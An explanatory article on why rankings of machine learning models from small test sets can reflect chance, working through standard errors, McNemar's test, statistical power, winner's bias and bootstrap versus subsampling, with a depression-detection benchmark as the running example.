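# Why model rankings from one small test set can be due to chance, and how resampling the data shows it

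## What does it mean to say that one model is better than another?

Machine learning researchers usually rank models by scoring them on a test set, which is a set of examples with known answers that they held back from training. A model's score depends both on how good the model is and on which examples happened to be in the set. The smaller the set, the more the particular examples affect the score.

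Suppose two classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, process the same 56 recorded interviews and judge whether each person is depressed. Classifier A judges 45 people correctly and classifier B 42, so their accuracies are 80% and 75%. A did better on these 56 people, but that doesn't settle whether it would do better on the next 56, or on everyone a clinic might interview, which is usually what we want to know.

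The two classifiers are invented, but the 56 people are the official test set of E-DAIC, a collection of 275 interviews that researchers use to develop automatic depression detection. Another 163 interviews are for training, and the remaining 56 are for tuning models before the final test. According to *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026), most studies on E-DAIC report their results on this one test set, and a lead of a few points there should not be taken as proof of a superior method. Each person in the test set accounts for 1.8 points, so a lead of a few points amounts to two or three people.

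### A score from a sample

The *population* is all the cases that a claim about a model covers. For A and B, the population might be every adult who could sit for such an interview. Nobody can test a model on all of them, so researchers test it on a *sample*, here the 56 people, and treat the score as an estimate of the model's score on the population.

The *metric* is the rule that turns right and wrong answers into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are right; the error rate is the share that are wrong. A useless model can still have fairly high accuracy. By Ishikawa and Duke's counts, 86 of the 275 people in E-DAIC have the label "depressed", so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would be 69% accurate without identifying any of them. Studies in this field commonly report macro-F1 instead. F1 is high for a category only if the model finds most of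 its members and rarely puts anyone else in it, and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the categories. The same classifier would have a macro-F1 of 0.41 out of 1. Two metrics can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders, even without any effect of chance. The example uses accuracy because its arithmetic is easy.

Now imagine drawing 56 new people from the same population, again and again, and scoring A each time. The scores would scatter. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such a score and the accuracy on the whole population. If p is the accuracy and n the number of test examples, it is

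√( p(1 − p) / n )

Substituting A's observed 80% for the unknown p gives a typical error of 5.3 points. The same calculation for B gives 5.8 points. The two classifiers' scores differ by 5.4 points, which is about as large as the typical error of either score alone.

The standard error of an accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. It is largest when the model is right half the time, where it equals √(0.25/n). *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that in this worst case, a standard error of one percentage point requires about 2,500 examples, and 95% confidence of landing within one point of the true accuracy requires about 10,000.

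A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval reaches about two standard errors to each side of the score, which gives 70% to 91% for A and 64% to 86% for B. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that if people compute such intervals repeatedly and all the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. It does not follow that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The overlap between A's range and B's also doesn't settle which is better, since both classified the same people and probably misclassified many of the same ones.

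A *significance test* assesses the difference directly. It starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that A and B have the same error rate on the population, and measures how unusual the observed result would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose both classifiers are right about 38 people and both are wrong about 7. They disagree on the other 11, where A is right 7 times and B 4 times. Under the null hypothesis, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and eleven tosses split 7 to 4 or more unevenly about 55% of the time. This probability, 0.55, is the P value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the P value is at most 0.05, so A's lead is far from significant.

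The calculation behind the 0.55 assumes that only chance is at work, so the 0.55 cannot be the probability that chance produced the lead. Greenland and colleagues list this misinterpretation among the common ones. The 0.55 also does not show that A and B are equally good, because a test with 56 people could easily miss a real difference of several points.

### Two questions in one

So far, A and B have been models that are already trained. Each was produced by a *learning algorithm*, the whole procedure that turns training data into a trained model, and each depends partly on the data used to train it.

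A *split* is a division of a data set into training and test examples. E-DAIC comes with one fixed split for everyone. For other data sets, a computer usually draws the examples at random, starting from a number called the *seed*, and a different seed gives a different split. A random split can be lopsided. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) shows a random split of the Iris data set, which has 50 flowers from each of three species. The 50-flower test set contained 12 flowers of one species, 22 of another and 16 of the third. Seeds also determine the random parts of training, such as a neural network's starting weights. With another seed, training on the same 163 interviews could have produced a somewhat different A.

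"Which is better?" can be a question about trained models or about the algorithms that train them. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. A company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and sells it inside the machine, so it wants the best trained model. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter needs the algorithm that will do best on training data the company has never seen, because the filter keeps learning from the messages each user flags.

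Both quantities can be written down. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, the expected error of a trained model is

R(g) = E[ ℓ(g(X), Y) ]

Here g is the trained model, X is an input (an interview), and Y is the right answer for it. The pair (X, Y) is drawn at random from the population, and E is the average over that population. The loss ℓ compares the model's answer g(X) with Y. For plain classification, the loss is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ, so R(g) is the probability that the model gets a randomly chosen person wrong. Trained model A is better than trained model B if R(A) is smaller than R(B).

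For a learning algorithm the corresponding quantity is

Rₙ(F) = E[ R(F(D, ξ)) ]

F is the algorithm, D is a training set of n examples from the population, and ξ (xi) is the random choices made during training. F(D, ξ) is the trained model, and R is still its expected error. E now averages over both the random choices and all the training sets of size n that could have been drawn. The size n matters because an algorithm that does best with 163 interviews may not do best with 10,000.

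Eve and colleagues count the search for good settings and the decision when to stop training as parts of the algorithm F, as long as these steps use only training data. If a research group tunes its own method for a month but runs a rival's with default settings, the difference in tuning is a large part of what it is comparing.

The two questions can have opposite answers. An algorithm might produce a model with 82% accuracy nine times out of ten and one with 50% accuracy the tenth time, for an average of 78.8%. A second algorithm that reliably produces a model with 80% accuracy is the better algorithm, but nine times out of ten the first algorithm's model would be more accurate, even on an unlimited test set.

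Someone who deploys a particular model cares about that model's error, while a researcher who compares methods may care about the average error over training sets (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, *Cross-validation*, 2021). Problems arise when a claim about methods rests on one trained model from each. Dietterich lists four sources of random variation in such a comparison: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. The standard errors and the P value computed above account for chance in the choice of test examples, including random label errors in the test set. They don't measure variation from training, which can only be estimated by running the algorithm more than once.

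People who compare language models mostly test them as they are, so their question is about trained models. (A seed may still matter if a model picks its words at random, since it can then answer the same question differently the next time.) But the distinction between sample and population still applies in full. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on exactly the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, the performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Anyone who says that a model is better at chemistry, and not merely at these particular chemistry questions, is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

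### Chance error and biased samples

All the arithmetic above assumes that the test examples are a random sample from the population. The error is then a *chance error*, which would differ in size and perhaps direction in another sample, and would tend to be smaller in a larger one. A *biased sample* systematically leaves out or over-represents part of the population, and collecting more data in the same way does not correct the bias.

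In opinion research, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 it was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. By May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by about 4 points at that time, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

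Bradley and colleagues explain this with an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √( (N − n) / n ) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the size of the sample. σ measures how much people differ from one another. The critical term, ρ, is the correlation between whether a person's answer gets into the data and what the answer is. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Without random sampling, the square root can make the error much larger. With 250,000 respondents out of roughly 250 million adults, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points.

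A bias of this kind can distort a ranking as well as the scores. Raschka points out that if every model's score is too low by the same amount, their order stays the same, but the bias may not be equal across models. The Facebook survey, for example, overestimated vaccination in some states more than in others. In March 2021 its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the official one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.31 on a scale where 1 means identical order, 0 no relation and −1 reversed order. By May, tau had risen to 0.78.

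E-DAIC may have a bias of its own. An animated character called Ellie conducts the interviews. In some, a person in another room controlled Ellie, and in others the software ran autonomously. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) describes training and development sets that mix both kinds, and a test set of 56 interviews that are all autonomous. The organisers chose this split to find out how the absence of a human operator affects the detection of depression. The test set suits claims about autonomous interviewers. If a claim is also meant to cover interviews under human control, another 5,600 autonomous interviews would narrow the confidence interval without showing which model is better on the human-controlled ones.

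### How common small data sets are

Data sets of a few hundred examples are fairly normal in medicine, where each example is a patient, and in other fields too. In November 2026, Eve and colleagues looked at OpenML, a public repository of machine learning data sets. Among the most used fifth of its data sets, more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples.

They also list well-known data sets for tasks that people now give to language models. ACI-Bench, for writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, has 207 examples. CUAD, for reviewing legal contracts, has 510. MBPP, a collection of short programming problems with about 5,700 citations on Google Scholar, has 974. The expert-labelled part of PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, has 1,000.

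These figures count all the examples, or all those in the subset that researchers use. Researchers who train a model on the data must set some examples aside for testing. If they set aside a fifth of 1,000 examples, the test set has 200, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 3.5 points. A language model that needs no further training can be tested on all 1,000 examples, which lowers the standard error to 1.6 points.

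## How likely is chance to put the weaker model first?

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 78% on the population and another has 75%, and both are tested on the same 56 examples. The weaker model will score strictly higher on about a quarter of such test sets. That figure depends on the size of the test set, the true gap between the models and how often they disagree.

### The standard error of a difference

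We start with a single model and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true accuracy is p, the average score is p. Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the average squared score is also p. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so it is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent examples divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error used earlier, √( p(1 − p) / n ).

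For two models, subtract the weaker model's mark from the stronger model's on every example. The result is +1 if only the stronger model is right, −1 if only the weaker one is, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average of these results is the true gap, g. Their square is 1 whenever exactly one model is right, so the average square is the share of such examples, the *disagreement rate* d. The variance is then d − g², and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

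√( (d − g²) / n )

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same variance for language models and shows that the bootstrap, which redraws the test examples at random, also gives this variance.

Suppose the two models in the example disagree on 20% of the population. With d = 0.2, g = 0.03 and n = 56, the standard error is √(0.1991 / 56), or 6.0 points, which is twice the 3-point gap we want to detect.

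Examples on which the models agree add zero to the difference between their scores, so they don't affect which model is ahead. On average, the order depends on about 11 of the 56 people. The other 45 only make the lead smaller as a percentage.

If each model had been tested on a separate set of 56 people, the two variances would add, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 8.0 points. In a *paired comparison*, both models face the same examples, so an easy set raises both scores and the effect largely cancels in the difference. Here, pairing reduces the standard error as much as having 1.8 times as many examples would.

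A disagreement rate of 0.2 is realistic, at least for language models of similar quality. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's marks. At 75% accuracy that is 0.19. The rule sometimes fails, for instance when models do little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

Wang also calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models near 50% accuracy, a lead must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired analysis, and about 8 in a paired one. If each model answers every problem many times and the analysis uses the averages, 2 to 4 points can be enough, because much of the disagreement between language models comes from randomness in how they generate text.

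### The probability of a wrong order

The observed difference varies around the true gap of 3 points with a standard error of 6.0 points. The weaker model ranks first when chance shifts the difference in its favor by more than 3 points, which is half a standard error. If the variation follows a normal distribution, this happens 31% of the time.

The normal curve is continuous, so it doesn't account for tied scores. An exact calculation uses the three possible outcomes for each person. Only the stronger model is right with probability (d + g)/2 = 0.115, only the weaker model is right with probability (d − g)/2 = 0.085, and the two agree with probability 0.8. Summing over all the ways 56 people can fall into these groups gives a 26% chance that the weaker model scores strictly higher and an 11% chance of a tie, so the stronger model comes out ahead on fewer than two thirds of the test sets.

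The table shows the results of the same calculation for other test set sizes and gaps between the models, with d = 0.2 throughout. Each cell gives the chance that the weaker model scores higher, followed by the chance of a tie.

| Test examples | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 3 points | True gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 38%, tie 12% | 26%, tie 11% | 16%, tie 8% |
| 200 | 35%, tie 6% | 15%, tie 4% | 5%, tie 2% |
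| 500 | 29%, tie 4% | 6%, tie 1% | 0.5%, tie 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 15%, tie 1% | 0.1%, tie under 0.1% | under 0.1% for both |

With a gap of one point, a test set of 56 examples is not much better than a coin toss at identifying the stronger model, and even a set of 2,000 puts the weaker model first about one time in seven. These numbers depend on how often the two models disagree, because for the same gap, models that rarely disagree are easier to rank correctly.

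### McNemar's test

In practice nobody knows the true gap, so we have to argue from the observed disagreements. Classifier A alone was right about 7 people, and B alone about 4. The coin-toss calculation for these 11 disagreements is an exact version of *McNemar's test*, which Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, describe as a standard way to compare two systems on one test set. Eleven tosses of a fair coin have 2,048 equally likely sequences, and A gets seven or more in 562 of them. Counting the equally lopsided results in B's favour doubles this to 1,124, so the probability of a split at least this lopsided is 1,124 / 2,048, or about 0.55.

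An older and quicker version of the test computes

(7 − 4)² / (7 + 4) = 0.82

and looks this value up in the chi-squared distribution, which gives a P value of 0.37. The approximation is poor with so few disagreements. The exact test has the opposite fault and is rather too cautious, because eleven tosses allow only a few distinct P values. Gorman and Bedrick use a compromise, the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of a result exactly as lopsided as the observed one. It gives 0.39 here. The choice makes no difference to the conclusion about A and B, but it could in a closer case. The software library that Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes switches from the exact test to the approximation at 25 disagreements.

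A P value doesn't give the probability that B is really the better model. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) uses the size of the test set and the reported difference to estimate this kind of probability for published claims, and finds that unsubstantiated claims of superiority are common in the field. Such an estimate needs an assumption about which gaps were plausible before the test. If every value of A's long-run share of the disagreements, from 0 to 100%, was equally plausible, a result of 7 against 4 leaves a 19% probability that B is better. This assumption favors A, because new methods seldom beat good old ones by much. If we expect small gaps from the start, the probability moves closer to 50%.

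### How many examples are enough?

The *power* of a comparison is the probability that it yields a significant result when a real gap of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To get there, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, plus 0.84 so that the observed gap clears the threshold four times out of five. Setting g equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

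n ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The gap of 3 points requires 7.85 × 0.1991 / 0.0009, or about 1,740 examples, some thirty times the 56 we have. A gap of 5 points requires about 620 examples, and a gap of 1 point about 15,700. Because g² is tiny compared with d in all these cases, the number of examples required is roughly proportional to the disagreement rate divided by the square of the gap.

With 56 examples, the power to detect the 3-point gap is only a few per cent. The rare significant results greatly exaggerate the gap when they favour the stronger model, and occasionally they favour the weaker one. If the models disagree on eleven examples, one model must win at least ten of them to reach significance in the exact test, since 9 against 2 has a P value of 0.065. Ten against one is a lead of nine examples, or 16 points, which is more than five times the true gap.

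Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) drew language-processing researchers' attention to this problem in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They simulated McNemar's test for a new model that is truly 2 points better than the old one and disagrees with it on 10% of examples. With 500 test examples, the power (the chance of detecting the gap) was about 25%, and significant results exaggerated the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, the power was nearly 80% and the factor was 1.1. For a gap of 4 points, 500 examples would have been enough. They would also have been enough for the 2-point gap if the models had disagreed on only 2.5% of examples, because nearly all of the disagreements would then have favoured the better model.

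Card and colleagues then estimated the smallest gap between models that the test sets in GLUE, a then-popular collection of language-understanding tasks, could detect with 80% power. For WNLI, which has 147 test examples, it was 5.3 points, while papers that claimed a new record reported an average improvement of 1.7. Even MRPC, with 1,725 test examples, could only detect a gap of 1.6 points, and the average claimed improvement was 0.6. The best models were already so good that there was little room for larger improvements. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the past comparisons they collected had adequate power. These figures are from 2020, and the top scores have changed since, but the same arithmetic applies to any two models with close scores.

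### The best of many

Chance is more likely to put a weaker model first when there are more than two models. Suppose nine models have a true accuracy of 75%, a tenth has 78%, and every pair disagrees on 20% of cases. On a test set of 56 cases, the tenth model ranks first only about a quarter of the time. Any one of the weaker models is unlikely to score far above its true accuracy, but it is much more likely that at least one of the nine will.

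The winner's score is also too high on average. Take ten models that are all equally good. The error in each score has a part that all ten share, because the test set happened to be easy or hard, and a part of its own. When we subtract one score from another the shared part cancels, and what remains is the sum of two unshared variances. As the variance of the difference is d/n for equally good models, each unshared error has a typical size of

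√( d / (2n) ) = √( 0.2 / 112 ) = 4.2 points

The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winner looks about 6.5 points better than it is (1.54 × 4.2). The shared part doesn't add to this bias, because it is as likely to be positive as negative. With two models the bias would be 2.4 points, and with a hundred it would be 10.6.

This calculation assumes that the test set is a random sample, the models are equally good, every pair has the same disagreement rate, and the unshared errors are independent and roughly normal. Closely related models disagree less, which reduces the bias. The bias is also smaller when one model is far ahead of the rest, because that model would win regardless of luck.

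The direction of the bias doesn't depend on these details. On any test set, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best model, and that model's score is correct on average. The average winning score is therefore at least as high as the best model's true accuracy, and higher than the true accuracy of any weaker model that happens to win. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* sketches a short proof of this for choosing among settings of a learning algorithm, and credits Jensen and Cohen with the first report of the problem in machine learning. *Multiple-rule bias in the comparison of classification rules* (Yousefi, Hua and Dougherty, 2011) analyses how picking the method with the lowest estimated error biases both the estimate of that method's error and the estimate of its advantage over the others.

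*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (Boulesteix and Strobl, 2009) shows how large the effect can be on real medical data. Boulesteix and Strobl took two well-known data sets on gene activity, one with 62 samples of normal and cancerous colon tissue and one with 102 samples of prostate tissue. They shuffled the labels so that the genes no longer contained any information about which samples were cancerous. They then tried 124 classifiers on the shuffled data, all variants of ten standard methods with different settings and different ways of choosing genes. They estimated each classifier's error by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part once after training on the other four.

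They repeated the shuffling 20 times. For the colon data, the best of the 124 classifiers had a median error of 31%, although there was nothing to learn. The median error over all the classifiers was 43%, and calling every sample cancerous would have given an error of 35%. For the prostate data, the best classifier had a median error of 41%, against 52% for all of them. A large part of the bias came from choosing among the ten methods, and adjusting the settings as well increased it only moderately.

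With the true labels, the best classifier for the colon data had an error of 11%, compared with 31% for the best result on shuffled labels, so the genes do carry information. Boulesteix and Strobl propose reporting the two figures together because the comparison accounts for the number of classifiers tried. Where there is enough data, they prefer to test the chosen classifier on examples that haven't been used before.

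They also repeated the search with the true labels on random subsets, down to 60% of the samples, and the error of the best classifier hardly changed. Individual classifiers do get worse with less training data, but their estimated errors also scatter more widely on smaller samples, which makes the luckiest one look better, and the two effects roughly cancelled. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, on the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, notes that selection can even make small studies report higher accuracy than large ones. It cites a competition in which all 29 entrants overestimated the accuracy of their own classifiers, by almost 20 points on average. Selection may not account for all of that gap. Classifiers may also do worse on new patients because they differ from the old ones, and people may be less careful with their own estimates when they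 know that an independent test will follow.

Researchers can select data sets as well as models. *Reporting bias when using real data sets to analyze classification performance* (2010) simulated what happens when someone tries a new method on several small data sets and publishes only the best or second-best result. The bias was generally larger than a difference people would consider important.

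In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much selecting a winner on public leaderboards of language models inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They drew smaller sets of tasks at random from each benchmark, picked the winner on each set, and measured how much worse that winner did on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's actual size. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks, the two models tied for first place in February 2026 scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues put the inflation at 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of these rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

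For two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, the estimates were 3.1 and 3.9 points. Both are below the 6.5 points in the example, as expected when the models are not all equally good. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.4 points, and the correction reduced the discrepancy to 0.7 points. Their estimates treat the tasks as independent draws and account only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. If a developer has tuned a model to the benchmark, its score may be inflated by much more. Halving the winner's bias takes about four times as many tasks, for the same reason that halving a standard error does.

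### Neighbours in a ranking

People usually care most about whether the first model in a ranking is really better than the second, which is also usually the hardest thing to determine. Suppose that ten models are spread evenly over 18 points of accuracy, so that neighbours are 2 points apart. With a disagreement rate of 0.2, it takes about 3,900 examples to tell neighbours apart with 80% power, but only about 240 for models four places apart. Adding more models to the same range narrows the gaps between neighbours, while the standard error stays the same. Neighbours may be similar models that seldom disagree, which reduces the number of examples needed. But halving the disagreement rate only halves that number, while halving the gap quadruples it.

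Ranking models by score also makes equally good models appear to differ in quality. On 56 examples, the best and worst scores among ten equally good models would differ by 13 points on average, and the top two scores by 2.3 points.

A ranking of ten models involves 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten are equally good, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false finding at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the 45 comparisons produce 2.25 false findings on average. These tend to occur together, because a model that scores high by chance can appear to beat several others at once, but the chance of at least one is still about 63% under the assumptions used for the winner's bias. Testing only the most striking pair doesn't avoid the problem, because picking that pair requires looking at all 45.

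The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 comparisons the threshold is 0.0011. If two models disagree on eleven people, only an 11 to 0 split has a P value that low. The correction also raises the number of examples needed to detect the 3-point gap from about 1,740 to about 3,700. Holm's method gives the same protection against false findings but loses less power to detect real differences. It sorts the P values, compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

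Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published accuracies of nine 2024 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after the correction. Each had a P value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so it would have passed the usual threshold if it had been the only comparison. But Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, not the answers to individual questions, and so had to use an unpaired test. If Wang's rule of thumb holds for these models, pairing would shrink the standard errors by about 30%, and all three gaps would probably be significant even after the correction.

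## What does each way of resampling the data test?

The formulas so far apply to accuracy, but resampling works equally well for macro-F1 and other metrics that have no simple formula. It estimates the effect of chance by repeating the comparison on altered versions of the same data. Some procedures change only the test examples, some change the training examples as well, and some change only the random choices made during training. A ranking can be stable under one of these changes and unstable under another.

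### Bootstrapping the test examples

The bootstrap treats the test set as if it were the population and draws new test sets from it. For two trained models the steps are:

1. Test both models on all n examples and record which answers were right.
2. Draw n examples at random from the set, putting each one back before drawing the next.
3. Compute both scores on the drawn examples, counting an example twice if it came up twice, and note which model is ahead.
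4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 10,000.

The bootstrap varies only the composition of the test set. The models and their recorded answers stay the same, so it addresses the question about trained models. Sometimes that is the only open question. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) points out that the test data are the only remaining source of variation when the models come from a competition or through a company's interface.

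In the example with 56 people, A alone was right about 7 and B alone about 4. A stays ahead in about 78% of the resamples, ties in 8% and trails in 14%. A's lead has a standard deviation of 5.9 points across the resamples, which matches the formula √((d − g²)/n) with the observed disagreement rate d and gap g. The usual 95% interval around the observed lead of 5.4 points runs from 6 points behind to 17 points ahead.

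Extra resamples make these percentages more precise, but they add no information about A and B. With 10,000 resamples, the 78% is accurate to within about one point. With 100, it could be off by eight points.

Every model has to be scored on the same resample, or the advantage of a paired comparison is lost. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) follows this rule in a ranking of eight language models. Each of the middle four kept its rank in only 27% to 48% of resamples. If four models swapped places at random, each would keep its rank 25% of the time, so the order of the middle four means little.

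Resampling also requires deciding what counts as one example. If a clinic recorded each patient five times, the recordings are not five independent cases, and the resampling should draw whole patients. The same applies to benchmarks whose questions come in groups. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares two ways of resampling a combined score that includes MMLU. MMLU accounted for a median of 9% of the variance in the combined score when its questions were drawn singly, and 87% when whole subjects were drawn. However, a hard draw of subjects lowers every model's score, and much of that cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The standard error used to judge first place hardly changed, from 0.0040 to 0.0041. Drawing whole subjects is the right choice if the claim is meant to cover subjects that the benchmark doesn't include.

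### Why 78% is not the probability that A is better

The bootstrap starts from a set in which A leads by three people, so A really is better in the imitation population, by 5.4 points. The 78% is how often a new sample of 56 would put A ahead if the real population looked exactly like these 56 people, but we don't know whether it does.

Suppose A and B are equally good. On most test sets, one will still score higher by chance, and the bootstrap resamples data that already contain that lead. If we count a tie as half a win for each model, the leader wins about 75% of the resamples on average. A wins 82%, counted the same way, which is only a little more than chance typically produces.

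A test of the null hypothesis needs a distribution with its centre at zero. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, shows the contrast with a student's data on television commercials. Ten half-hours on basic cable channels contained 9.21 minutes of commercials on average, and ten on the more expensive channels contained 6.87. A *permutation test* shuffles the labels "basic" and "extended" among the twenty observations, as if they meant nothing. The shuffled differences centre on zero, and only 0.5% of them were as large as the observed 2.34 minutes. The bootstrap distribution centres on 2.34 instead, and its middle 95% runs from 0.87 to 3.84. It shows how precise the estimate is. (Hesterberg warns that such intervals are too short in samples this small.)

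For A and B, the matching permutation test swaps the two models' results on each person with probability one half. Swapping makes no difference for people on whom the models agree, so the test is the same as the earlier coin-toss calculation, with a P value of 0.55. The bootstrap gives much the same information but is easier to misread. B wins 18% of the resamples, counting ties as halves, and doubling that gives 36%, close to the P value of 0.37 from the quick version of McNemar's test.

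The bootstrap share is close to the probability that A is better if we assume that every possible gap was equally plausible before the test. The earlier calculation, which used that kind of assumption, gave 81%. The probability is lower if small gaps are more likely than large ones. For example, if true gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, a lead of 5.4 points with a standard error of 5.9 gives A only a 62% probability of being better.

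### The trap in subsampling

Subsampling looks like a harmless variation on the bootstrap:

1. Record both models' answers on all N test examples.
2. Choose a fraction f, such as 90%, and draw that share of the examples without putting any back.
3. Score and rank the models on the examples drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the ranking stays the same.

Taking 90% subsamples, like the bootstrap, varies only the test examples, but it varies them much less because each subsample leaves out only a tenth of the test set. If we take 50 of the 56 people, A stays ahead in 98% of the subsamples and trails in 0.1%. B can overtake A only if the six people left out include at least four more of A's wins than of B's. The uncertainty about which model is better hasn't changed, because the data are the same as before.

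The size of the effect follows from two steps. Let σ² be the variance of the individual results within the test set. The average of N draws with replacement has a variance of σ²/N, which is the bootstrap's. A subsample contains only fN examples, which raises the variance to σ²/(fN). Drawing without replacement then multiplies it by (N − fN)/(N − 1), or about 1 − f. *A bootstrap analysis for finite populations* (2018) gives this factor, known as the finite population correction. Altogether,

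variance over subsamples ≈ (1 − f)/f × variance over bootstrap resamples

At f = 0.9 the ratio is one ninth, so the scores scatter a third as widely as they should. As f approaches 1 the ratio falls to zero, and every ranking looks perfectly stable. At f = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so half-size subsamples scatter as much as bootstrap resamples do. In subsamples of 28 of the 56 people, A is ahead 73% of the time and behind 11% of the time. Ties are more common than in the bootstrap because each subsample is smaller.

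*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports stability figures of this kind for a benchmark of 899 questions. Jin, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsamples at each of three sizes, recomputed the ranking of the top ten models on each one, and compared it with the ranking on the full set.

| Share of questions drawn | Variance relative to the bootstrap | Average Kendall's tau | Leader stays first |
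|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.43 | 0.93 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.97 | 100% |

The second column comes from the formula and assumes draws without replacement. The reported figures fit that assumption. With replacement, a leader that stays first in 94% of the half-size draws would be expected to stay first in about 98% of the draws of 90% of the data, but this one stayed first in all of them. Only the top row is comparable to a bootstrap. That row is still a good result for the leader, which was 3.25 points ahead of the second model. Jin and colleagues warn that the benchmark cannot distinguish models less than roughly 2 points apart. The formula predicts an improvement from the top row to the bottom one for any benchmark, so the improvement is no further evidence that the ranking is reliable.

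*Sample size effects in multivariate fitting of correlated data* (2008) corrects for the shrinkage by multiplying the variance across subsamples by (N − J)/J, where J of the N observations are left out of each subsample. This factor equals f/(1 − f). It is 1 for half-size subsamples, so they need no correction.

The smaller variance is the right one when a claim is about benchmark accuracy in NIST's sense, the score on one fixed benchmark. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, on a random part of a benchmark and estimates a result for the whole benchmark. It multiplies the bootstrap's standard error by the square root of (N − n)/(N − 1), where n is the number of tasks tested and N the number in the benchmark. If n equals N, no uncertainty remains about the score on that benchmark. For a claim about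 generalized accuracy, the correction makes almost no difference, because the 56 people are a tiny fraction of the population.

Drawing fewer examples than the test set contains, with replacement, makes the scores vary more than they do in the ordinary bootstrap. Xu and colleagues do this deliberately because the ordinary bootstrap can fail for ranks when models are nearly tied.

### Repeated random splitting

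To compare learning algorithms, we have to train them more than once. The most direct way is to divide the data again and again:

1. With a new seed, divide the whole data set at random into a training part and a test part of fixed sizes, such as 80% and 20%.
2. Train both algorithms from scratch on the training part, including any tuning.
3. Score the two trained models on the test part and record the difference.
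4. Return to step 1, and after the last round report the average difference and how often each algorithm was ahead.

Each new split changes the training and test examples, and usually the random choices in training too. The full data set and the size of the training set stay fixed. Both algorithms should get the same splits so that the comparison remains paired. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend sharing the other random seeds where possible. Sharing the seed for the starting weights doesn't help much if the algorithms are different kinds of neural network, but it does no harm.

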